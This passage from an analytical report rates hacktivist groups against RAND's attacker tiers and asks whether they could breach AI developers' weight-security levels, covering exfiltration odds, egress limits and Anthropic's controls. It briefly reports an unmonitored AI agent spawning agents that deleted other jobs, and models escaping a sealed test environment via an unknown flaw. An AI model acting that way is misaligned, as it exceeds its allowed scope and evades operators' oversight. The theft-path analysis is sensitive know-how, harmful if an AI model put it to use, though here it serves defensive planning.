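| Time | Several weeks | 2 to 3 months after the return in May | Several months |
| Labour | About 1 person-month | 3 to 30 person-months | About 40 person-months |
| Money | Up to $10,000 | Several thousand dollars, or about $100,000 with wages | Up to $1 million |
| Starting point | Personal infrastructure | Own malware and servers | Major infrastructure |

The low labour figure assumes three people working half-time for two months, and the high one assumes ten working full-time for three. If the hackers really worked on Aeroflot for a year, ten full-time people would have put in 120 person-months, three times the OC3 figure. The spending figure is a guess. Rented servers are cheap, so most of the cost would be wages. Ten people at $3,000 a month would cost $90,000 over three months. The group has not published accounts that could confirm the figure.

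Even the low estimate is about three times the labour of an OC2 operation. The Aeroflot attack therefore belongs in OC3, probably in its lower half.

RAND's OC3 score for expanding access against an average company is a fair match for the Cyber Partisans, whose strengths are patience, administrator access and custom tools for staying hidden. That doesn't mean every OC3 score in RAND's table fits them. For example, nothing public shows them finding zero-days as well as the best criminal groups do.

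### How much the victims' weaknesses explain

Aeroflot spent 858.8 million rubles, about $10.8 million, on cybersecurity in 2024, according to Meduza. That is more than ten times the budget of an OC3 operation. But two departments shared responsibility for security, each with its own budget and contractors. Some servers that staff used for remote work did not require a second login step. The January warning should have been enough to close the route through Bakka Soft. The hackers blamed outdated Windows software and poor passwords, and claimed that the chief executive had not changed his password since 2022.

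Success against such a target is weak evidence of a high tier. At the midpoints of RAND's bands, an OC2 operation has a 50% chance of expanding its access inside an average company, and an OC3 operation has a 90% chance. One success is therefore only 1.8 times as likely from an OC3 attacker as from an OC2 attacker. Four independent successes with no failures would be about ten times as likely, which would be much stronger evidence. But nobody outside the group knows how many networks the Cyber Partisans tried and failed to enter, or how often defenders quickly removed them.

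Time undetected also depends on how closely the network is monitored, so a two-year stay in a loosely monitored network may take less skill than two weeks in one with a good security team. Rosstat would be a better test, since the hackers said its security was more robust than Aeroflot's, but only their own statement supports that comparison. There is no confirmed case of an independent hacktivist group staying for months in a network as closely monitored as a frontier developer's should be.

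### Wiping a company and reaching one guarded file

Administrator access helps an attacker destroy a company's computers or steal model weights. For destruction, the attacker can send the same command to thousands of machines at once, and the attack succeeds even if many of them survive. Theft requires reaching the specific machines that hold the weights. The thief also has to stay hidden until the copying is finished, whereas a destructive attacker no longer needs to hide once the wiper runs.

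Leaks of ordinary files have a similar limitation. The intruders at Aeroflot could publish whatever they came across, including pilots' medical records, and almost any of it would embarrass the airline. Their success doesn't show that they could have obtained a specific file that the airline had worked hard to protect.

Still, administrator access would be a serious threat to a developer. An intruder who controls employees' laptops can watch the few people allowed to access the weights, and Vasilek already records keystrokes and screens. Whether the intruder can then reach the weights depends on whether the company keeps them on separate systems that its ordinary administrators can't control.

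The Cyber Partisans' early work in Belarus is better evidence on this point than the Aeroflot attack. Gallagher reports that they released secret recordings from a government wiretapping system. Culverwell notes that the recordings revealed Belarus had been listening in on the embassy of Russia, its closest ally. A government has strong reasons to protect such an archive, so the target was guarded and not just convenient. Former police officers in the opposition helped authenticate the group's stolen files.

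The comparison with model weights is weaker because the Belarusian state, according to Shemetovets herself, lacks the skilled staff to defend its networks. An insider may also have helped. The group has spoken of recruiting employees to "open the door", although Kaspersky saw only phishing emails in the attacks it studied and suspected that such stories were meant to mislead. The theft shows that volunteers can find and take a secret that a state wanted to keep, but not that they could do so against a competent security team.

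## Hacktivist names operated or helped by states

Governments were probably behind many of the most damaging attacks carried out under hacktivist names, so those attacks are poor evidence of what activists can do. If state-run personas count as hacktivists, the group's range extends into the lower end of OC4. Without them, the best public example of hacktivist capability is still the Cyber Partisans' attack on Aeroflot, which falls in OC3.

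### How far a state can be involved

The lightest form of state involvement is tolerance, in which a government chooses not to prosecute a group. The group's members can then work for months without fearing arrest, but they gain no new skills.

A government can also direct a group by choosing its targets or paying for its attacks. US prosecutors allege that someone linked to Russian military intelligence told CARR's leaders what kinds of targets to attack, and that this person's organisation paid for services such as rented traffic floods. CARR's methods stayed simple. DomainTools' *Nation-State Targeting of Water Systems 2024–2026* (2026) describes an attack the group claimed in Muleshoe, Texas, in which intruders used a remote control screen to make a water tank overflow for 30 to 45 minutes.

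A government has more effect on a group's capability when it supplies tools or access. It might give the group a zero-day, or access to a network that government hackers have already entered. In the most extreme cases, officials or their contractors do the hacking themselves and use the hacktivist name only for publicity. Such an attack reflects the government's capability, and the group may have no volunteers at all.

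Outsiders often can't tell how closely a state is involved with a hacktivist group. DomainTools' *The Pro-Iran Hacktivist Ecosystem 2026* (2026) profiles 20 groups on Iran's side and concludes that many probably receive something between state tolerance and active support. Most of the groups use basic methods. One, 313 Team, said it used a rented traffic-flooding service against the makers of the Ubuntu operating system in May 2026. DomainTools rated only Handala as more able to cause damage than the others.

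### Handala

Handala presents itself as a pro-Palestinian collective. In March 2026 the Justice Department seized two of its websites and two belonging to an earlier hacktivist front, and said that Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security had used all four.

The FBI connected the sites through shared leak pages, Iranian internet addresses and a common "playbook" of destructive attacks and publicity using stolen data. This is fairly strong evidence, though a seizure warrant requires only probable cause, and a judge grants it without hearing from the accused. The Iranian addresses show where the operators work, but not who employs them. In July, DomainTools still described formal command links as unconfirmed. I give more weight to the Justice Department, which can demand records that a private company never sees.

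Handala's most destructive attack was on Stryker, a US medical technology company, on March 11, 2026. According to The Record's *FBI takes down leak sites tied to Iran’s Ministry of Intelligence*, the hackers erased more than 200,000 devices with the wipe feature in Microsoft Intune, a tool for managing company devices remotely. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, puts the number in the thousands. Some Maryland hospitals temporarily cut their connections to Stryker.

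The Justice Department calls this a "destructive malware attack", but if The Record is right, the attackers needed no malware to wipe the devices, only control of an account that could send the command. The number of devices wiped shows how much power that account had, but it is weak evidence of how hard the account was to take over.

Losing its websites hardly slowed the group. The Canadian news channel CP24 (2026) reported that the group soon had a new one. On March 27 it released emails from the private account of the FBI's director, Kash Patel. The FBI said the material was old and contained no government information, according to *From FBI chief to US jails* (Stephen N R, 2026).

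In November 2026, Handala stole data about inmates in several US jails and sent bomb threats to their jail-issued tablets. Officials at three jails confirmed the threats to Reuters, whose investigation the Jerusalem Post published as *Handala hackers steal US inmate data, send bomb threats across multiple states*. The group shared about 130 gigabytes of data as proof. It said it had compromised three companies that supply jails, but one of them, Tech Friends, denied being a target and said that another, Prodigy Solutions, ran Tech Friends' software on its own servers. Reuters could not identify the third. A break-in at Prodigy alone might explain everything that Reuters saw.

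An attack through a supplier could also work against an AI developer. RAND rates this route as much more feasible for OC3 than for OC2, so the jail operation is some evidence of OC3 capability. But a small supplier of jail technology may be easier to break into than the average company RAND assumes in its scores.

The best evidence for a higher tier comes from an older persona, Homeland Justice, whose website was among the four the FBI seized. Homeland Justice claimed responsibility for the 2022 attacks on the government of Albania, which sheltered an Iranian opposition group. CISA found that the hackers had been inside Albanian networks for over a year, and Microsoft, which helped investigate, dated the first entry to May 2021, about 14 months before the destructive attack. The SolarWinds intruders stayed undetected for about as long.

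Microsoft also found that separate Iranian teams divided the work. One broke in through a flaw publicly known since 2019 and copied emails, and another later ran the destructive software. Check Point, an Israeli security company, described similar handovers in attacks on Israeli organisations in 2024. The team behind the persona may therefore have had little to do with breaking in or staying hidden, the two stages that matter most for stealing model weights.

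### CyberAv3ngers

CyberAv3ngers became known in late 2023 for attacking Israeli-made controllers at US water utilities. The group compromised at least 75 devices and put anti-Israel messages on their screens. The devices still had their default passwords, as Trend Micro notes, so these attacks were at the OC1 level.

The evidence that Iran runs CyberAv3ngers is strong. A US government advisory reposted in Red Sky Alliance's *CISA Alert Code* ties the group to the cyber command of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The security company Securonix notes that the US Treasury sanctioned six of the command's officials over the attacks. Treasury didn't have to prove its case in court, but it named specific people, which is stronger evidence than a guess based on the group's slogans. DomainTools, cited in The Hacker News' *Iran-Linked Hackers Escalate Campaign Targeting U.S. and U.K. Water and Energy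 Systems* (2026), describes CyberAv3ngers as the publicity arm of a Guards hacking unit called Shahid Kaveh.

The group's tools have improved since 2023. In December 2024, the security company Claroty analysed IOCONTROL, custom malware that it linked to the group. It can run on many kinds of connected device, including routers, firewalls and fuel pumps, and it survives a restart. A lasting foothold on a firewall would be far more useful for stealing model weights than a defaced screen, though the attacker would still have to move from there to the machines that hold the weights.

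Palo Alto Networks found that between February 2025 and August 2026 the group expanded its attacks from one manufacturer's controllers to those of several manufacturers. Its hackers mostly connected through the controllers' normal communication protocols, which made the traffic harder to notice. US agencies describe an overlapping campaign by "Iranian-affiliated" attackers. The security company IOActive (2026) reports that at one US victim, the intruders rewrote a controller's program to disable its safety shutdown and alarms. Doing that deliberately requires some understanding of the equipment, which the pro-Russia groups often lack.

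The attackers in that campaign also exploited a flaw in Rockwell controllers that let them bypass the login. Tenable's *Coordinated "cyberattack" on U.S. water utilities* lists it as a 2021 vulnerability with no patch from the vendor. Because the flaw was already known, using it is not evidence that the group can find zero-days.

CyberAv3ngers used custom malware and kept up its work for a year and a half, which puts it in OC3. I would not rate it higher on this evidence, because breaking into one exposed device after another is much easier than staying hidden in a single well-monitored network for as long.

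Damage is an especially poor guide to capability here. In October 2026, hackers turned up the temperature of refrigerators at 700 French shops, which spoiled food, started fires in 15 places and caused tens of millions of euros in losses. The attackers mainly used the controllers' web panels, some of which staff could reach over the internet. Five French agencies blamed Shahid Kaveh, but Cimpanu (2026), in *France blames Iran for the October supermarket fridge hacks*, reports that US intelligence had only low confidence in an Iranian link and that several independent researchers mainly suspected someone else.

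### Predatory Sparrow

Predatory Sparrow attacks Iranian targets and presents itself as a hacktivist group. In June 2022 it claimed attacks on three Iranian steel companies and published a video that appears to show molten steel spilling across a factory floor after the workers left. The company that ran the plant said it had prevented structural damage. If the hackers did cause the spill and time it to avoid injuries, they understood the plant's operations well.

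Its best-known attacks came during the war between Israel and Iran in June 2025. On June 17 the group said it had destroyed the data of the state-owned Bank Sepah, which it accused of financing Iran's military. Customers had trouble using their accounts, but no independent investigator has published a figure for how much data the bank lost.

The next day it attacked Nobitex, Iran's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The evidence for this attack is much better, because Nobitex confirmed the intrusion and anyone can follow the payments on public ledgers. Elliptic, a company that traces cryptocurrency, found that the hackers had moved more than $90 million to addresses that spelled out insults to the Revolutionary Guards. Finding the keys needed to spend from such long custom addresses would take an impossible amount of computing, so the hackers had almost certainly destroyed the money. They then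 published Nobitex's source code.

Of all the attacks in this section, the Nobitex hack is the closest to a theft of model weights, because the hackers had to gain control of a valuable secret that the company had every reason to guard. One large difference is that the keys that control cryptocurrency are tiny, so exfiltrating them is no obstacle. Another is that the hackers emptied the "hot" wallets, which an exchange keeps online for daily payments, while Nobitex said that the funds it stored offline were safe. The hot wallets would correspond to the copies of the weights that a developer uses to answer customers' questions, and the offline funds to a copy on a disconnected machine.

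The evidence linking Israel to Predatory Sparrow is weaker than the evidence linking Iran to the other two groups. Israel has not acknowledged any connection. In 2021, unnamed US defence officials told the *New York Times* that Israel was behind an attack on Iran's petrol stations that Predatory Sparrow had claimed. Israeli journalists hinted that Israel was also behind the attack on the steel plants, and Israel's defence minister reportedly ordered an inquiry into the leaks. The remaining evidence is the group's skill, choice of targets and timing.

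Some technical evidence is consistent with an independent group. Check Point linked the malware from the steel attack to an earlier attack on Iran's railways, which it had attributed to Indra, a self-described opposition group. Check Point argued at the time that hackers could do such damage without a state behind them. Burning $90 million rules out ordinary criminals but not committed activists, who might do it to make a point.

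I think state involvement is likely but unproven. The operations fit at least OC3. Rating them higher would require evidence of how many people took part and how long they had access to the target's systems, and nobody has published any.

### An independent group with a state's help

The hardest case to classify is a group of real volunteers who receive a zero-day or network access from a government. That help counts towards the operation's tier, and since a single zero-day can cost many times the OC2 budget, receiving one would move the operation into OC3.

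The odds of success may change much less. The table below estimates how different gifts change the odds of the three-step theft from an average company, using the midpoints of RAND's scores. It assumes that the gift always works and that success at one step doesn't affect the next.

| Operation | Getting in | Widening access | Finding a less secure copy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC2, no help | 70% | 50% | 30% | about 11% |
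| OC2 with a zero-day for getting in | 100% | 50% | 30% | 15% |
| OC2 with a zero-day for widening access | 70% | 100% | 30% | 21% |
| OC2 with administrator access | 100% | 100% | 30% | 30% |
| OC3, no help | 90% | 90% | 50% | about 41% |

A zero-day for getting in is the least useful help a state could give, because an OC2 attacker already has a good chance of getting in by tricking an employee. If the state provides administrator access, the group's odds of stealing the weights nearly triple, but they are still lower than an ordinary OC3 operation's because the group has to find the weights by itself. A state that also showed the group where the weights were would have carried out most of the theft.

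We can rate the group itself by what it could still do if the state's help stopped. CARR offers a partial test, because its administrators founded Z-Pentest and kept using the same methods without Russian military intelligence. Those methods evidently didn't require the state's support. A group that depended on donated zero-days would presumably drop back to OC2 once it had used them up.

I know of no public case in which a state gave independent activists a zero-day. The handover in Albania was between teams working for the same government. Giving one to activists would also be risky, because careless volunteers could expose a flaw that the state's own hackers wanted to use again. A state that wanted a developer's weights for itself would have little reason to involve people who like to publish what they steal. If it wanted the weights made public, its own staff could steal them and release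 them under a hacktivist name.

### How the counting rule changes the placement

| Who counts as a hacktivist | Best public example | Highest tier the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| Independent groups only | Cyber Partisans at Aeroflot | OC3, lower half |
| Also groups that a state directs or supplies | CARR | No change |
| Also state-run personas | Homeland Justice in Albania | OC4, lower end |

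The OC4 rating depends on RAND's rule that an operation between two definitions belongs to the higher tier. The Albanian intrusion lasted longer than the "several months" of an OC3 operation, and its operators had a government's legal protection. It is a weak OC4, because the number of people involved is unknown and they got in through an old flaw. A sponsor could assign a better team than any that has yet worked under a hacktivist name, but rating personas by everything their sponsors could do would mean rating the states instead.

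Developers have good reason to count state-run personas when they plan for hacktivists, because a company that had planned only for volunteers would be badly prepared for a team from an intelligence ministry. The intruder is the same whatever name appears on Telegram, and developers may not learn who it was for months. A month after the French refrigerator attacks, France and US intelligence still disagreed about how firmly to blame Iran.

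The company doesn't have to move all hacktivists up to OC4. If it already plans for state operations at that tier, its defences cover the personas too, and listing them as hacktivists would count the same attackers twice. The risk is greatest for a developer that lists hacktivists among the attackers it must stop but excludes states that target it specifically, as Anthropic's ASL-3 standard does. Such a developer should say whether it classes a group like Handala with the hacktivists or with the excluded states.

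A forecast about activists should include only independent groups, because their behaviour has different causes from that of state-backed groups. Volunteers might attack an AI developer because they object to its products, and their ability to do so depends on who they can recruit. Handala's attack on Stryker came less than two weeks after the US–Iran conflict began on February 28, 2026. Counting it would make hacktivists look much more capable that spring, even if the independent groups' abilities had not changed.

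Excluding state-linked personas can make independent hacktivists look less capable than they are, because analysts often treat great skill as a sign of state backing. If they reclassify every highly skilled group as a state operation, independent hacktivists will look limited whatever they achieve. A group should therefore be excluded only if evidence other than skill links it to a state, such as payments, internet addresses or named officials. Handala and CyberAv3ngers meet that standard, but Predatory Sparrow doesn't clearly meet it, so a forecast should allow some chance that an independent group carried out the Nobitex attack.

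## What well-secured weight storage demands of an attacker

OC3 is the highest tier that any independent hacktivist group has reached on the public record. Whether a group at that tier could steal a frontier model depends on how well the developer guards the weights. RAND sorts these defences into five security levels, SL1 to SL5. A developer at SL3 should stop most OC3 operations, but one at SL2 can be much less confident of doing so.

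### The five security levels

Nevo and colleagues worked with their experts to list the minimum measures for each level. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Operations it should stop | Main additions for protecting weights | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | Access controls, a log of who opens sensitive files, a second login step | No number given |
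| SL2 | OC2 | Weights only on servers, a guarded store for encryption keys, hardware security keys, monitoring of every copy | No number given |
| SL3 | OC3 | Dedicated devices, narrow software interfaces, approval by more than one person, anomaly detection | 2 |
| SL4 | OC4 | Isolated storage, hardware limits on output, encryption of the weights while in use | 4 |
| SL5 | OC5 | A completely isolated network, except for the copies that serve customers | 8 |

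The last column gives the number of layers that work separately, so that an intruder who gets past one still faces the next. If an intruder had a 30% chance of beating each layer, the chance of beating them all would be 9% with two layers, 0.8% with four and less than 0.01% with eight. This holds only if the layers are independent, so two controls that one administrator account can switch off count as a single layer.

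RAND doesn't offer the levels as a formal standard, and none of them guarantees protection. A system at any level from SL1 to SL4 "can likely" stop operations of the corresponding tier. The wording for SL5 is weaker, and Nevo and colleagues judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach it. They also warn that spending more on one kind of defence doesn't make up for gaps in another. A developer with excellent software security and a poorly guarded data centre would still fall short of SL3.

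### From an employee's laptop to the weights

Suppose an intruder already controls a research engineer's laptop at a developer that meets SL2. The laptop contains no weights, because the developer keeps them only on servers, where it encrypts them and protects the encryption keys with a separate system. Staff also need a hardware security key to log in to sensitive systems, so a stolen password is useless by itself, and the hardware key won't respond to a fake login page. To continue, the intruder needs to be skilled at lateral movement without the reused passwords that hacktivists have often relied on.

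The next obstacle is central storage. An SL2 developer keeps all copies of the weights on a limited number of systems and monitors any copying, so an intruder needs access to those systems and can't look for a less protected copy elsewhere. Nevo and colleagues treat centralisation as a prerequisite for many other protections, since a developer can't monitor a copy it has lost track of.

At SL3, the machines that hold the weights do nothing except store and protect them, so fewer people and programs have a reason to connect to them. The developer also sets up honeypots, which are decoys that raise an alarm when somebody touches them. In October 2024, Anthropic planned honeypots that included fake model weights (Anthropic 2026). Such decoys are most likely to catch intruders who explore a network widely and take whatever looks valuable, as the intruders did in the best-documented hacktivist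 thefts. To avoid the decoys, an outsider would have to learn about the developer's systems slowly and quietly.

An intruder who reaches the right machines as a legitimate user would then meet a narrow software interface. Authorised staff can use it to ask the model questions or run approved experiments, but it gives them no simple way to copy the weights. Hijacking a researcher's account therefore gives the intruder only that researcher's access. Going further would probably require a new flaw in the interface, whose code the developer keeps as small as possible. Because the program is private, brokers are unlikely to have a ready-made attack for sale. Phineas Fisher said that he tested his tool on other organisations' devices before using it on Hacking Team, which an attacker could not do with a private interface.

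A breach in April 2026 shows that attackers can gain use of a model without obtaining its weights. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained a digital key to several models, including Mythos Preview, which remained reachable for about two weeks. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's commentary on the company's report of the same name, Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and the contractors never reached the weights.

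SL3 also requires more than one person to approve sensitive access, so controlling a single account, even a senior one, is no longer enough. The intruder would have to compromise or deceive a second employee, who must check why the first one needs the weights. Hacktivists have deceived administrators before, but here they would need a convincing reason that fits the company's current work, and each failed attempt may start an investigation.

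Anomaly detection limits how long an intruder can go unnoticed, whereas the other controls limit access. Software looks for unusual behaviour around the weights, and people review sensitive activity by hand. The developer regularly searches for signs of a break-in and compares its machines with a clean reference copy to find unauthorised changes. RAND also expects an SL3 security team to have experience with advanced persistent threats. An intruder has to know what normal activity looks like and imitate it for as long as the theft takes. Aeroflot's defenders, who watched their network much less closely, noticed the Cyber Partisans after perhaps six months.

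SL4 is designed on the assumption that software will fail. The developer isolates the weight storage and allows connections only through specialised hardware. It also uses confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted in memory while working on it, so even someone with full control of the operating system can't simply read the weights. This makes administrator rights, the Cyber Partisans' main strength, much less useful. An intruder would need flaws in chips or in the specialised devices, or physical access to the data centre, and would have to get through four independent layers.

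The final SL4 obstacle is an egress limit enforced by hardware. An intruder who controlled every program on the storage machines still couldn't raise that limit.

### How long the copying takes

The time needed to copy the weights is their size divided by the transfer rate. One terabyte is 8 trillion bits, so a 1 gigabit-per-second connection carries it in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. The table gives the copying time at four speeds and the chance that a thief finishes unnoticed if defenders have a 1%, 5% or 20% chance of noticing the transfer on any one day. In the 5% column, the chance of finishing unnoticed is 0.95^t, where t is the copying time in days.

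| Rate | Time for one terabyte | Unseen at 1% a day | Unseen at 5% a day | Unseen at 20% a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours | Over 99% | Over 99% | 98% |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours | 99% | 95% | 81% |
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days | 91% | 62% | 13% |
| 1 Mbit/s | 93 days | 39% | 1% | Close to 0% |

The daily detection chances are illustrative, but they show that an egress limit and good monitoring depend on each other. At 1 gigabit per second, even a security team with a 20% daily chance of noticing the theft would nearly always be too late. If that chance were 1%, more than a third of thefts would succeed even with a cap of 1 megabit per second.

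A frontier model would probably take longer to copy than the table suggests. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report describes model weights as "multi-terabyte". Copying two terabytes at 10 megabits per second would take 18.5 days, and with a 5% chance of detection each day, the thief's chance of finishing undetected would fall from 62% to 39%. At 1 megabit per second, copying would take about six months, and that chance would be less than one in ten thousand.

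The Cyber Partisans' last unbroken stay in Aeroflot's network was 8 to 13 weeks. Copying one terabyte at 1 megabit per second would take slightly more than 13 weeks, not counting the time needed to find the weights. If defenders interrupt the copying halfway, the attacker gains little, because an incomplete set of weights generally won't run as a model.

The formula probably overstates the thief's risk over long periods, because it treats each day as a fresh chance of discovery. A transfer that has gone unnoticed for a month may be one the defenders' tools can't detect, in which case the second month carries less risk than the first. Research on compressing model weights suggests a thief could shrink the files before sending them, so their size alone is a weak defence.

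Nevo and colleagues describe a "heated debate" among their experts over output limits. Some thought a developer could set useful limits without much effect on legitimate work. Others thought limits were ineffective and would seriously damage that work.

A cap on outbound bandwidth may be more workable for servers that only answer customers than for research clusters. A model's answers are mostly text, and at about four bytes per token, 10 megabits per second would carry roughly 300,000 tokens every second, which is plenty for a modest group of servers. A large service would need many such groups, though, and a thief who controlled several could combine their allowances. Research clusters are harder to cap because staff move datasets and unfinished models between them.

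### What Anthropic has built

Anthropic has published more detail than most about its defences. When it activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, it described a few important measures from a set of more than 100 new controls. The controls were designed to protect against attackers including hacktivists.

One of Anthropic's controls was an egress limit, which caps how fast data can leave the environments that hold the weights. Anthropic called its limits "preliminary" and more experimental than its other controls. It expected the rates to become low enough "over time" to make stealing the weights unnoticed very difficult, which implies that they weren't that low yet. Developing the limits had already forced the company to find out how data was leaving its systems. Anthropic hasn't publicly given a rate, so outsiders can't tell which row of the table applies. The limits are also enforced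 in the network, whereas SL4 calls for enforcement in hardware.

A second measure, two-party control, closely matches RAND's SL3. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Anthropic also introduced software allowlisting, which lets only approved programs run on employees' devices. The company claims that this, together with its monitoring software, blocks "less sophisticated malware". A custom backdoor such as the Cyber Partisans' Vasilek wouldn't be on the approved list, so the group would need to work on the laptop without it.

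Changes to the most sensitive code need extra review. About 5.2% of Anthropic's employees worked on security or related tasks at the time, near the bottom of the 5–10% the company had expected to need.

The February 2026 Risk Report listed ten notable controls. Anthropic had begun requiring privileged cloud accounts to log in again every hour, which shortens the useful life of a stolen session. It also rejected sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, even when the credentials were valid. This should stop hackers who steal a login and use it from their own servers, as hacktivists usually would.

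*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists the same ten controls and notes that Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of them, without identifying which. Anthropic has good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but the redactions mean that readers know what the controls are for and not how well they work.

An incident in the same report suggests that Anthropic's monitoring had gaps. An employee whose AI use wasn't being logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents, also unmonitored, and one of them deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic learned of the problem from the missing jobs. Nothing in the account indicates that the cluster held model weights, and the failure was in monitoring AI agents, not human intruders. Still, an intruder who deleted nothing might have gone unnoticed there for longer.

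In April 2026 Anthropic began a broader effort to harden its systems because it judged that its exposure was growing faster than its defences. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that fewer people and programs now have standing access to systems that contain weights, and that computing clusters block all outbound traffic by default. A thief would therefore need an approved route out before the egress limit mattered. Anthropic also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers, five times the core membership that the Cyber Partisans claim, to security, reliability and privacy work.

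Anthropic does not claim to be at SL4. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. The policy also recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" across the industry once models could help moderately resourced teams make new kinds of biological or chemical weapons, or could dramatically speed up research in sensitive fields. The company says it can't promise to follow that recommendation if its competitors don't.

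Isolated storage is the hardest part. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October 19 it had built a prototype of its main work processes under extreme security and was testing how much this would reduce productivity. It planned to move some of the systems that answer questions into isolated environments "in the near future", but had put less effort into the matching physical controls. Separately, it aims to achieve most of a long list of company-wide security improvements by July 1, 2027.

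### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and outside assessments

OpenAI appears to have taken some similar steps. The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that the company had moved some of its technology to offline computers and begun to block internet connections that nobody had specifically approved. Controls of this kind suit an SL3 or SL4 defence, though it isn't possible to tell from a newspaper report how completely OpenAI applied them.

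Google DeepMind's safety policy, as updated in 2025, recommends security around SL2 for models that could give serious help with weapons or cyberattacks, SL3 for models that greatly accelerate AI research, and SL4 for models that could automate it. These levels are targets and don't describe Google's current security. The strongest hacktivists could steal a model secured only to SL2.

The most direct outside assessment appeared on December 4, 2026, when the *Financial Times* reported on security reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic. Two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the same placement. The rating deserves some caution because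 the sources are anonymous and the reviews are not public, but it fits Anthropic's own account of which attackers it aims to stop.

News coverage concentrated on the danger from China and other states, but for hacktivists the words "just below" matter more. SL3 defences are designed for a group like the Cyber Partisans. A developer just below SL3 has most of them, and whether an attack succeeds may depend on whether the group happens to find the missing one.

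An earlier critique, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, argues that Anthropic's promise to withstand corporate spies covers teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and that the company probably couldn't stop them. All three offer Anthropic's models through their own cloud services and have far more resources and opportunities than any volunteer group. Even if the critique is right, we can infer little about hacktivists from it.

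The rating also depends on what SL3 ought to contain. Nevo and colleagues found strong agreement among their experts about SL1 and SL2. On SL3, some experts wanted slightly more security, some wanted slightly less, and others wanted to add or remove a few measures. They also disagreed about how many people should be able to access the weights. Some insisted on cutting the number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical.

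Experts disagreed much more about the higher levels. The most optimistic thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, including states, while the most pessimistic thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. The disagreement about SL3 is smaller, but it concerns the capability level of the best hacktivists, so a slightly weak version of SL3 might not stop them.

### How far hacktivists fall short at each level

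If a security level stops most operations of the matching tier, an attacker needs roughly the next tier up to have good odds. The table uses this rule of thumb to compare the labour an attacker would need with the labour used in two hacktivist operations: the attack on Aeroflot (30 person-months, at the high estimate) and a typical OC2 operation (about one person-month). It assumes that "years" in the OC5 definition means two years.

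| Level to beat | Tier with good odds | People | Labour in person-months | Compared with Aeroflot | Compared with OC2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | OC3 | 10 | About 40 | 1.3 times | 40 times |
| SL3 | OC4 | 100 | 1,200 | 40 times | 1,200 times |
| SL4 | OC5 | 1,000 | 24,000 | 800 times | 24,000 times |

Most groups that can break into a network would still fail at SL2. They lack the staff and time for an OC3 operation, and they have little practice at quietly expanding their access when passwords alone don't work. The Cyber Partisans have nearly enough skill, staff and time, but they still fall short on access. They would have to get from an ordinary employee's account to a few closely watched servers, and their known victims didn't guard anything that way. Theft by such a group is a realistic possibility for an SL2 developer.

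At SL3 the gap in skills becomes serious. A group would need to find a new flaw in private software, deceive a second employee and hide from a team that hunts for intruders. Phineas Fisher may have been able to find such flaws, and the Cyber Partisans have shown some skill at staying hidden, but no independent group is publicly known to have combined all three skills. A group would also need about ten times the staff that hacktivist groups have, including specialists in cloud systems and machine-learning infrastructure as well as hackers. The theft would take about a year, including time to copy the weights under an egress limit, while hacktivists' longest well-documented intrusions have lasted months. A single stolen identity would no longer provide enough access.

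AI tools could narrow the SL3 gap faster than recruitment. Anthropic cites OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure that its models had used a previously unknown vulnerability to escape a sealed test environment. Hacktivists don't control those models, but downloadable ones may catch up within a year or so. A group with such a model would still need a way to reach the private software, and an agent that tries many things quickly is likely to set off the anomaly detection.

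No publicly known independent group could breach SL4. A group would need to attack chips and specialised hardware, which requires laboratories as well as talent. It would also need a steady supply of zero-days to get through four independent layers of security. The work might take hundreds of people years, and a strict output limit could add months of copying. Some routes would also require entering a guarded building, and a volunteer has no government to arrange a cover story or prevent an arrest.

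That last gap applies to storage that developers have yet to build. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* said that no frontier developer, including Anthropic, could at the time withstand state attackers with new chains of zero-days.

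## Insiders, suppliers, spare copies and repeated attempts

A group too weak to get through a developer's main defences might still obtain the weights by another route. An employee could hand them over, a supplier could keep a copy on less secure machines, a customer could leak a copy, or one of many poor attempts could succeed by luck. A sympathetic employee is the strongest reason to doubt that weak groups are harmless, since one with the right access can raise an OC2 operation to OC3.

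### A sympathetic employee

RAND puts insiders in OC3 despite their small resources, so a volunteer group that would normally manage OC2 operations is running an OC3 operation as soon as an insider joins. The other members are no more skilled than before, and the group drops back to OC2 if the insider leaves.

How much an employee helps depends on their job. In the three-step theft from an average company, an ordinary employee who lets the group in raises an OC2 operation's chance of success from about 11% to 15%, and an administrator who shares full access raises it to 30%. If the employee can read the weights, the group can skip all three steps and only has to copy the weights.

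Governments have lost secrets to politically motivated insiders. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, gave hundreds of thousands of military and diplomatic documents to WikiLeaks, which published them without having to break into the army's network. Edward Snowden, a contractor, took a large number of documents from the National Security Agency in 2013. Both held security clearances, for which the US government vets people more thoroughly than most companies vet their staff.

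Nevo and colleagues may underrate hacktivists when they score bribery and cooperation at only 1 for OC2, because an employee who believes in the cause may not ask for money. The group still has to find that person, and if it approaches the wrong employee, the developer's security team may hear about it. Its cause also has to give the employee a reason to publish the weights. Employees who think AI models should be free to everyone might want to release them, but those who think a model is dangerous have a strong reason not to.

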